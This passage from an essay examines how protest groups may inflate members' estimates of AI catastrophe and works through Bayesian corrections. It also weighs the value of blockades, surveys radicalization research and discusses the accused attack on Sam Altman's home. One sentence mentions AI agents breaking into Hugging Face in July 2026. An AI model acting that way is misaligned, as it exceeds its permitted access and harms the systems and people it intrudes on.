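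Suppose heads means the string contains a word, and people find the word half the time. Out of 100 people, about 50 will get a string with a word, and 25 of those will find it and become certain of heads. The other 75 find nothing. The coin landed heads for 25 of them, so an ideal reasoner who found nothing would lower their confidence in heads to one third, and the average across all 100 people would stay at 50%. Dorst argues that people can rationally lower it by less, because they can't be sure whether they should have noticed a word. If they drop only to 45%, the average rises to about 59%. Among people for whom tails means there is a word, average confidence in heads falls by the same amount, and anyone can predict both shifts before the coin lands.

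An activist who finds a flaw in an objection to her view knows that the objection fails, but if she finds none, she can still suspect that there is one. If her group has her look for flaws in objections all year, her confidence in that view is likely to rise.

These models make it harder to call polarized people stupid or lazy, but that defense doesn't cover someone who has learned how the process works. Josefine Pallavicini, Bjørn Hallsson and Klemens Kappel, who ran simulations of the same kind as Olsson's, concluded that the simulated people couldn't respond to higher-order evidence (evidence about how reliable their own reasoning is), as real people can. In Dorst's puzzle, people who found a word have nothing to correct. Those who found nothing, and then learn that people miss half the words, should lower their confidence that there is a word from 45% to one third.

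The activist should also consider how her group gathered its arguments. Suppose she has heard six arguments for doom, each of which would double her odds if it came from a neutral search. Together they would then multiply her odds by 64. But a group of clever, worried people might well come up with six such arguments even if the danger were slight. If the group were certain to do so when the danger is great and had a 50% chance of doing so when it is slight, hearing six arguments would only double her odds.

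This sum too heavily discounts arguments she can check for herself. A mathematical proof is equally good whether its discoverer hoped for the result or dreaded it. But most steps in the case for extinction from AI are judgements of what is likely, which depend on the alternatives someone has thought of. So she should discount an argument less the more of it she has checked, and hardly at all where it relies on a fact sceptics also accept.

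### An activist who went from 40% to 90%

The activist can roughly estimate how much her group affected her by comparing herself with people who follow the same news but don't attend the meetings. Suppose these outsiders' estimates rose from 10% to 20% during her year in the group. Their odds went from 1/9 to 1/4, a factor of 2.25. Hers went from 2/3 to 9, a factor of 13.5, which is six times as large.

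If she had reacted to the year's events as the outsiders did, her odds would now be 2/3 × 2.25 = 1.5, a credence of 60%. This removes the extra shift, but she still has to correct for self-selection. Her odds were already six times the outsiders' when she joined, and she may have joined partly because she had overestimated the danger. With a reliability of 0.5 and the outsiders' 20% as her reference estimate, she moves halfway to that estimate in log-odds. Her odds become the square root of 1.5 × 0.25, or about 0.61, a credence of 38%.

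| | Odds | Credence |
|---|---|---|
| When she joined | 0.67 | 40% |
| Now | 9 | 90% |
| If she had shifted only as much as outsiders | 1.5 | 60% |
| After also moving halfway to the outsiders' 20% | 0.61 | 38% |

These figures are all invented, but the outsiders' shift is close to a real one. The median in AI Impacts' surveys of researchers rose from 5% to 10%, which multiplied the odds by 2.1.

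### Removing the same shift twice

The activist could easily get a much lower answer by mistake. She might first correct her present 90% for self-selection, which lowers it to 60%. If she then divides her odds by six because her group made them grow six times as much as they should have, they fall from 1.5 to 0.25, or a probability of 20%. She would then hold exactly the outsiders' estimate, as if she had no ability to judge the evidence.

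The mistake is to overlook that the selection correction has already removed part of the group's effect. Her present odds of 9 are 36 times the outsiders' odds of 0.25. Her odds were already six times theirs when she joined, and the extra shift multiplied them by six again. Moving halfway to the outsiders in log-odds takes the square root of the whole gap, so each factor of six shrinks to about 2.45. She then has only a factor of 2.45 left to remove for the group's effect, and 1.5 / 2.45 is about 0.61, or 38% again. The two corrections can be made in either order, as long as she removes only what remains of the group's effect.

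The mistake can lead to absurd results. If she had joined at 20% and the rest of the example stayed the same, the mistaken method would take her to 9%, which is below both her starting point and the outsiders' present estimate, even though the year's events had made everyone more worried. The correct calculation gives 27%.

An activist who doesn't remember her starting credence can't separate the effect of self-selection from that of group polarization. Two corrections would overlap by an unknown amount, so she would do better to make a single correction from 90%, using a lower reliability to account for her year of one-sided discussion.

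### Memory, news and real learning

The 38% depends heavily on assumptions that she can't check very well:

| What is different from the example | After removing the group's effect | After also moving halfway to outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 38% |
| She really joined at 20% | 36% | 27% |
| She really joined at 60% | 77% | 48% |
| Outsiders should have moved to 33%, not 20% | 75% | 55% |
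| Half of her extra shift, in log-odds, was real learning | 79% | 49% |
| All of her extra shift was real learning | 90% | 60% |

Few people write down their probability of AI catastrophe when they join a protest group. An activist may later exaggerate her early doubts, as the anti-abortion activists Ziad Munson studied may have done, or she may wrongly feel that she always knew about the danger. Her old messages to friends would be better evidence than her memory, although "I'm getting really scared about this AI stuff" could mean 10% or 60%.

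The outsiders may also be a poor standard. Many people who don't follow AI may have missed the news that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, or not understood what it implied. If the event deserved a larger reaction than theirs, the activist's calculation removes some of the confidence she was right to gain. In the table, doubling the shift that the outsiders should have made raises her final estimate from 38% to 55%, a bigger change than any error in her memory is likely to cause. AI Impacts collected its most recent answers 19 months before the attack, so they don't measure how researchers reacted to it.

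She can reduce this problem by choosing well-informed outsiders, such as security researchers who read the technical reports on the attack but belong to no campaign. She shouldn't select for people who have become very worried, because she would then be selecting for the group's opinion again.

Some of her extra shift was probably real learning, since a person who spends a year reading about AI will know relevant things that casual followers of the news don't. To find out how much, she could give her best arguments to several thoughtful people outside the group and see how far their views move. After Nate Soares's talk, the odds implied by the Harvard audience's mean credence were about 1.3 times as high as before. That is far less than six, but the talk lasted only an hour and most of the audience already knew the subject well.

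Even if everything she learned was sound, she ends at 60%, not 90%. The selection correction still applies because a person can learn a lot but misjudge what it implies.

The inputs are too uncertain for the calculation to show whether she should be at 38% or 48%. But it suggests that staying at 90% would require the unusual assumptions that her whole extra shift was learning and that her judgement was almost perfectly reliable.

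### Minorities that turn out to be right

A serious objection to a rule like this is that it would have silenced people who were right when nearly everyone else was wrong. Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that the continents move, and most geologists rejected the idea until the 1960s. If he had kept moving his estimate towards theirs, he might have given up.

The rule does have a drawback for such people. Suppose 100 small groups are each 90% sure of a different alarming claim that most people reject, and 40 of them are right. If they all lowered their confidence to 40%, the 40 correct groups would move further from the truth, and the other 60 would move much closer to it. By the usual measure, the squared distance between a credence and the truth (1 for true, 0 for false), the average error across all the groups would fall by about half, from 0.49 to 0.24.

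If 90 of the 100 groups were right, coming down to 40% would make things much worse. Nobody has an unbiased count, because successes like Wegener's are easier to remember than failures. An activist who thinks her group is more like Wegener needs a reason that members of the mistaken groups couldn't also give. Strong conviction isn't such a reason, and neither is the number of arguments she knows.

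The rule also doesn't always favour the majority. Suppose an employee of an AI company put the risk at 10% when she joined, and now puts it at 2% after a year among colleagues who think the danger is exaggerated. Over the same year, outsiders moved from 10% to 20%. If she had reacted to the year's events as they did, she would be at 20% too. Correcting for group polarization therefore multiplies her odds by about 12, a larger change than the activist has to make.

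A single correction, from 60% to 38%, already allows for the evidence of her unreliability. If she kept correcting the result, to 28%, then 24% and so on, she would count the same evidence again each time, until nothing of her own judgement was left. She may also doubt whether she chose the right reliability, but she could have set it too low as easily as too high, so this doubt gives her no general reason to go lower.

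Everyone has to judge her own reliability, since even a person who defers to others has to decide whom to trust. Christensen (2018) notes in *On Acting as Judge in One's Own (Epistemic) Case* that although courts forbid people to judge their own cases, thinkers often have no choice. Critics of higher-order evidence also have to do this, because a person who keeps her original estimate has judged herself reliable enough to keep it.

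A lower credence needn't stop anyone from speaking or doing research. *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors* (Yarandi 2023) describes "gray cases", in which learning about a belief's origins is worrying and can be a reason to investigate further, but doesn't justify giving the belief up. Wegener could have spent the same years collecting fossils and rock samples at 40% confidence as at 90%, and he might have looked harder for a force strong enough to move a continent, the part of his theory that critics found weakest.

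If someone tells the activist to wait for proof, she can fairly reply that she has less time than Wegener did. Geologists could wait half a century for surveys of the ocean floor, but if she is right about AI, the decisive evidence may come too late to use. The shortage of time may justify doing a lot at 38%, but it isn't evidence that the danger is greater, so it isn't a reason for her to go back to 90%.

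## What a discounted credence changes about breaking the law

An activist whose credence in catastrophe falls from 90% to 38% may have no reason to call off a blockade. Her decision may depend less on how likely catastrophe is than on whether the blockade would help prevent it, which is much harder to estimate.

### Expected benefit

Suppose the activist's credence is the probability that AI will kill everyone unless people stop it. The expected benefit of a blockade is then that probability, times the amount by which the blockade raises the chance that people do stop it, times the eight billion lives at stake. Lowering the credence from 90% to 38% divides the result by about 2.4:

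| Effect of the blockade on the chance that people stop the catastrophe | Expected lives saved at 90% | Expected lives saved at 38% |
|---|---|---|
| Raises it by one in a million | 7,200 | 3,040 |
| Raises it by one in a billion | 7.2 | 3.0 |
| Raises it by one in a trillion | 0.007 | 0.003 |
| Lowers it by one in a billion | −7.2 | −3.0 |

The first three rows differ by factors of 1,000, and nobody can tell which is right just by thinking about it. An activist could spend months working out whether her credence should be 38% or 48% and still be wrong about the blockade by a factor of a million.

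The blockade could also do harm, for example by alienating a politician who would have supported a treaty. No credence in doom can make a harmful blockade worthwhile. Someone who is 90% sure of the danger has more reason to avoid such a blockade than someone who is 38% sure, because she thinks it more likely that the treaty is needed.

The discount changes her decision only if her threshold for joining lies between 38% and 90%. For that, the good the blockade would do if the danger is real must be about 1.1 to 2.6 times the harm she would suffer. If she compares a week in jail with a one-in-a-million chance of saving everyone, her threshold is far below 38% and she will go with or without the discount. If she has small children and modest hopes for the blockade, the discount could keep her at home.

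Her group also influences how useful she thinks blockades are. People who expect blockades to backfire, as Maxime Fournes of PauseAI does, don't join Stop AI, so its members rarely hear from them at meetings. Suppose she thinks a blockade raises the chance of stopping the catastrophe by one in 10,000, while informed outsiders say one in a million. If she moves halfway towards them on a logarithmic scale, as she did with her credence, she gets one in 100,000. This divides the expected benefit by ten, four times as much as the discount to her credence does. This method doesn't work for outsiders who think the effect is negative, because negative numbers have no logarithm, so she would have to weigh their reasons directly.

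### Whether blockades backfire

Research on other movements suggests that disruptive protest makes the protesters less popular but may help more moderate groups with the same cause. In 2020 Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff published six experiments in which people read about moderate protests, such as marching peacefully, or extreme ones, such as blocking a highway. Those who read about the extreme protests identified less with the protesters and supported their movement less.

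In 2022 Brent Simpson, Willer and Feinberg showed 2,772 people descriptions of movements that had a moderate faction and, in some versions, a radical one. People supported the moderate faction more when the other faction used radical tactics, because the moderates looked more reasonable by comparison. Markus Ostarek and colleagues reported a similar effect outside the laboratory in 2024. They surveyed 1,415 people in Britain before and after the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted London's M25 motorway. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group. The survey had no control group that missed the news, so something else that month could have caused the change.

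If these results carry over to AI, Stop AI's blockades could reduce its own support and still help PauseAI, provided the public can tell the two groups apart. Participants in the 2022 experiments read a clear description of each faction, and Friends of the Earth had been famous in Britain for decades. But many people have heard of neither PauseAI nor Stop AI and could easily confuse their names. None of the studies measured whether a blockade changed a law or a company's plans, which is what an activist most needs to know.

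### The belief that lawful means have failed

Many defenders of civil disobedience say that it is justified only after lawful methods have failed. The philosopher John Rawls made this one of his conditions in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). It is also part of the necessity defence that Wynd Kaufmyn's lawyer planned to use, which in California requires a defendant to show that she had no adequate legal alternative. An activist therefore needs to judge how well lawful protest is working, and she could be wrong about this even if she is right about AI.

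Psychologists call the belief that a group can achieve change by acting together *group efficacy*. In 2011 Nicole Tausch and colleagues tested how it relates to lawful and unlawful action by surveying 332 students in Germany about protests against tuition fees, 156 Muslims in India about the disadvantages their group faced, and 466 British Muslims about British foreign policy. In general, people with a stronger sense of group efficacy were more inclined to act within society's rules, such as by demonstrating, and less inclined to break those rules, which can include using violence. Anger mostly predicted lawful action, while contempt for the other side predicted unlawful action.

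These findings fit the idea that people turn to extreme acts when they feel they have nothing to lose. But Tausch and colleagues measured beliefs and attitudes at the same time, so they can't show which came first. A student who had already decided to break the rules might tell a researcher that petitions are useless. The team also mostly recorded what people supported or said they would do, and many people who endorse an illegal act in a questionnaire would never carry it out.

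Later studies have had mixed results, partly because low efficacy can mean two things. Someone may turn to force because she has given up on peaceful methods or because she thinks force works. So in a 2016 study, Rim Saab, Tausch and two colleagues asked about the two beliefs separately.

Stop AI's members don't fit the nothing-to-lose pattern very well. They block doors openly, wait for the police and argue their case in court, which would make little sense if they thought nobody would listen. Sam Kirchner's alleged remark that "the nonviolence ship has sailed" fits the pattern better.

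An activist can more easily test her belief that lawful means have failed than her belief about extinction. Before a campaign starts, she could write down what would count as success a year later, such as a hearing in the state legislature or a certain number of new volunteers. If she decides this only afterwards, and already wants to blockade a door, almost any result will look like failure to her.

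### Radical opinions and radical acts

Even people who conclude that extreme acts are justified almost never commit them. The psychologists Clark McCauley and Sophia Moskalenko describe radical opinion and radical action as two separate pyramids, and a person can be near the top of one and at the bottom of the other. Most people are at the base of the opinion pyramid, where they are neutral. Above them are those who sympathise with a cause, then those who think violence for it is justified, and at the top the few who feel a personal duty to take part in that violence. The action pyramid runs from people who do nothing, through lawful activists and people who break the law, to terrorists.

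In a 2017 article on this model, McCauley and Moskalenko estimated that about 99% of people with radical opinions never act on them. They compared opinion polls with arrests. In polls after the attacks of 11 September 2001, a few per cent of Muslims in Western countries said that suicide bombing could be justified, which amounted to tens of thousands of people or more. The police connected far fewer to any plot. The estimate is rough, since people answer polls carelessly and the police miss some plots, but the gap is too large for these errors to explain.

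Some people also act without holding radical opinions first. McCauley and Moskalenko describe people who joined violent groups out of love for someone already inside, for excitement or status, or because they had lost their home or job and needed somewhere to belong. Ziad Munson found that many peaceful anti-abortion activists likewise came to an event with a friend before they had made up their minds.

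A higher credence in doom and the belief that violence is justified are therefore both poor guides to who will become violent. Other factors in people's lives help explain why some of them act. McCauley and Moskalenko (2014) suggested two profiles for attackers who act alone: a loner with a grievance and a mental disorder, and someone who feels other people's suffering so strongly that he thinks he has to act on it. They based these partly on earlier research on assassins and school attackers, who also tend to act alone, so the profiles are hypotheses more than tested categories.

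### The case of Daniel Moreno-Gama

Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Spring, Texas, is accused of attacking Sam Altman's home in April 2026. The attack injured nobody. Prosecutors say he then threatened to burn down OpenAI's headquarters and that he had written a document calling for the killing of AI executives. The document also asked others to join his movement, according to *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, 2026).

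He faces separate state and federal prosecutions. The state charges include two counts of attempted murder and carry sentences of 19 years to life, according to Newsmax's *Man Charged in Attack on Sam Altman's Home* (2026). He pleaded not guilty to them on 5 May (Newsday, 2026). The federal charges concern explosives and an unregistered firearm.

His public defender, Diamond Ward, says he is on the autism spectrum and was in an acute mental health crisis. She called the case "a property crime, at best", while the district attorney called it a targeted attack, according to KTVU's *Man accused of Molotov cocktail attack on Sam Altman held*. His parents said his mental health problems had begun recently and that he had never harmed anyone.

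At a hearing on 8 July, Ward said he had been suffering from acute psychosis and was now receiving treatment. The court heard that his diagnosis could qualify him for diversion, which replaces ordinary prosecution with treatment, but the defence was not seeking it at that stage. The judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). Both prosecutions were still pending then, and the law presumes him innocent.

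Moreno-Gama was on the edge of the protest groups. He joined PauseAI's Discord server, which anyone can join, about two years before the attack. PauseAI says he posted 34 messages there and had no other role in the organisation. In December 2025 he wrote, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act," and a moderator warned him that calls for violence would get him banned, according to The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026). PauseAI says none of his messages explicitly called for violence and that moderators flagged one as ambiguous, which was probably the December message.

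The man accused of trying to kill Sam Altman had asked on Stop AI's forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and the question caught the attention of journalists making a podcast about AI. When one of them asked what he meant, he said he was interested in "Luigi-ing some tech CEOs", according to Mills (2026), in *I Spoke to the Man Accused of Trying to Kill Sam Altman*. He was apparently referring to Luigi Mangione, who is accused of murdering an insurance executive. When Mills interviewed the forum user that January, he was 19, had a part-time job and was taking classes at a community college.

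He posted rarely, and people on both servers told him that violent talk was unacceptable. If his group had polarized him towards violence, we would expect him to have spent a lot of time talking with people who shared his views and leaned the same way on violence. Polarization in these groups should have pushed him towards nonviolence.

His fear of extinction could still have come partly from the forums. A count of his messages doesn't show how much he read, and someone can learn a movement's arguments without posting. Between January and March 2026 he published six long essays online, including one about human extinction. Writing them may have made him more certain, as the students Brauer and colleagues studied became when they repeated their views. He may also have had private conversations that the groups never saw.

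In June, police were looking for a young woman who had phoned his hotel to request a late checkout for him, and they thought she might be a co-conspirator, according to *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026). The call is weak evidence of a conspiracy. But if she did help him, he had at least one close companion, and what they said to each other might matter more than anything on the forums.

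On the public evidence, he is better described as someone at the edge of the movement than as a member radicalised by a close group. He shows signs of both of McCauley and Moskalenko's profiles. His lawyer describes a severe disorder, and the extinction essay includes an appeal to think of those who can't defend themselves. If the defence is right about psychosis, the movement's ideas may have influenced whom he blamed more than whether he became dangerous. Prosecutors say he planned the attack, but that doesn't settle whether he was psychotic, because people can plan while psychotic.

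### Who is responsible for the violence

Critics of the AI safety movement say its warnings lead to violence. Dossier's *AI Doomers Built a Radical Ideology* argues that if a threat could end humanity, people who judge acts by their consequences have no limit on what they may do to stop it. It accepts that the movement's leaders sincerely condemn violence but says they have never explained what their followers should do if peaceful methods fail.

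Dossier's argument doesn't address whether violence would work. In the table of expected benefits, an act that makes the catastrophe harder to stop has a negative value at any credence in doom, and becomes worse as the credence rises. Violence could easily be such an act, because it gives governments a reason to treat everyone worried about AI as a threat. Many people also think that attacking someone is wrong whatever its expected benefit, and being afraid of AI doesn't require them to give up that view.

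Dossier has found a weakness in relying on calculation alone to rule out violence. If the only objection is that violence doesn't work, a frightened person on his own may decide that this time it would. PauseAI and Stop AI both forbid violence outright, so their rules don't depend on any member's estimate of whether it would work.

The article is less convincing about the facts. Police arrested two people after reports of gunfire in a second incident at Altman's home that weekend. The article counts this as part of the same wave of ideological violence but offers no evidence that either suspect cared about AI. Three days before the attack on Altman's home, someone reportedly fired at the home of an Indianapolis councilman and left a note opposing data centres, but people often oppose data centres for reasons that have nothing to do with extinction.

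Technology company staff also disagreed about who was to blame. Altman first linked the attack to a critical magazine profile of him, which he called incendiary, a word he later took back. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said that some criticism of AI was "not necessarily responsible" and had consequences. His colleague Jason Wolfe objected to lumping all critics together as doomers but viewed Lehane's remarks more favorably after reading them in full, Duffy reports in *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly*.

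Research offers the critics some support. GNET's *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026) cites a study that found a "robust association" between fear of technology and support for political violence among American adults. However, people who distrust every institution may fear technology and approve of violence without one causing the other. In addition, the study measured opinions, which McCauley and Moskalenko found to be a poor guide to action.

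The movement's warnings could cause some violence even if violence is rare. If a message reaches 50 million people and makes one in ten million of them violent, there will be five attackers, although fear of AI would still be almost useless for predicting who they were. To know whether warnings cause violence, researchers would need to find out how many attacks would have happened without them.

The protest groups reply that they prevent violence. PauseAI warns that if people with real concerns have no peaceful outlet, more of them may act alone and without support. This fits Tausch and colleagues' finding that people who feel able to achieve something together are less drawn to extreme acts. The Moreno-Gama case is weak evidence against PauseAI's claim, because he had access to a peaceful group for two years and barely took part. But people who calmed down after joining such a group wouldn't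 appear in the news, so one failure is little evidence of how often these groups prevent violence.

Both sides could be right, since a speech may frighten some listeners into violence and lead others to volunteer. Staying silent would also do harm if AI is as dangerous as the protesters think. The efficacy research suggests that telling people that no lawful action can work may be riskier than telling them AI might kill them. A speaker can say that the danger is great and that a treaty is still possible, as long as she believes both.

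The dispute also affects the groups' reputations. The Decoder first described Moreno-Gama as probably a PauseAI follower, then added the group's denial. Fournes told Duffy he feared that such attacks would reflect badly on an overwhelmingly peaceful movement. The sociologist Doug McAdam, who studied the Freedom Summer volunteers, told Duffy that a radical fringe can make moderates more credible, and that the movement was gaining visibility and leverage even as people criticised the fringe. His point about public reaction doesn't make an attack right or show that this one helped.

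### Checks an activist can use

An activist who accepts all this still has to decide what to do, and some safeguards against error have more evidence behind them than others.

The simplest precaution is for an activist to write down her credence before she joins a group. Good evidence shows that she won't remember it accurately. In 1972 Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked Israeli students to estimate the likelihood of various outcomes of President Nixon's upcoming visits to China and the Soviet Union. The students later tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had to outcomes they believed had happened. An activist should also record how much good she thinks a blockade would do and how sure she would have to be before risking arrest, because a group can change these too. Nobody has tested whether keeping such a record makes activists more careful.

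She can also look for critics outside her group. Lord and Lepper, who worked on the 1979 death penalty experiment in which both sides became more convinced, tested ways to reduce the bias in a 1984 study with Elizabeth Preston. Telling people to be fair and unbiased made little difference. It helped much more to have them ask whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had reached the opposite result.

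Real critics seem to work better than members who pretend to disagree. Stefan Schulz-Hardt, Marc Jochims and Dieter Frey reported in 2002 that groups of managers and other employees looked for more balanced information when some members disagreed than when one played devil's advocate. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US would be an excellent critic of a planned blockade, because members couldn't dismiss her as a company spokesperson or someone who doesn't understand the danger.

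In Li and colleagues' experiment, groups with a member on each side hardly became more extreme, which is some direct support for mixed discussion. But at a joint meeting of Stop AI and PauseAI, people would disagree only about blockades, so the meeting would be a poor check on beliefs about extinction.

The unilateralist's curse gives a sound mathematical reason for a rule against deciding alone. But James Stoner's experiments suggest that discussing a plan can make a group accept more risk, so a vote on a blockade should include people who refused to join it.

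Such a rule also can't restrain someone who belongs to no group. It may help more if the people who hear such a person make a threat know what to do. Paul Gill, John Horgan and Paige Deckert studied 119 lone-actor terrorists and found in 2014 that about 64% had told family or friends that they intended to do something. The figure covers only people who became terrorists, so it doesn't show how many threats are serious. But it suggests that a forum should have a plan for reporting a threat as well as a rule for banning the person who makes it.

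The remaining check is to set stricter standards for acts that can't be undone, such as causing a death, than for acts that can be stopped, such as holding a weekly rally. Suppose a tactic is equally likely to do ten units of good a year for ten years or ten units of harm a year for ten years. If the activist can't stop it once it has started, its expected value is zero. If she can stop it after the first year when it proves harmful, its expected value is half of 100 minus half of 10, or 45.

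This check relies on reasoning, and no experiment has tested it on protesters. An activist might object that if AI is about to kill everyone, waiting can't be undone either. That is a reason to start lawful, reversible methods sooner and put more effort into them, but it isn't a good reason to relax the standard for violence, because someone who overestimates the danger or expects it too soon would find the same objection just as convincing.
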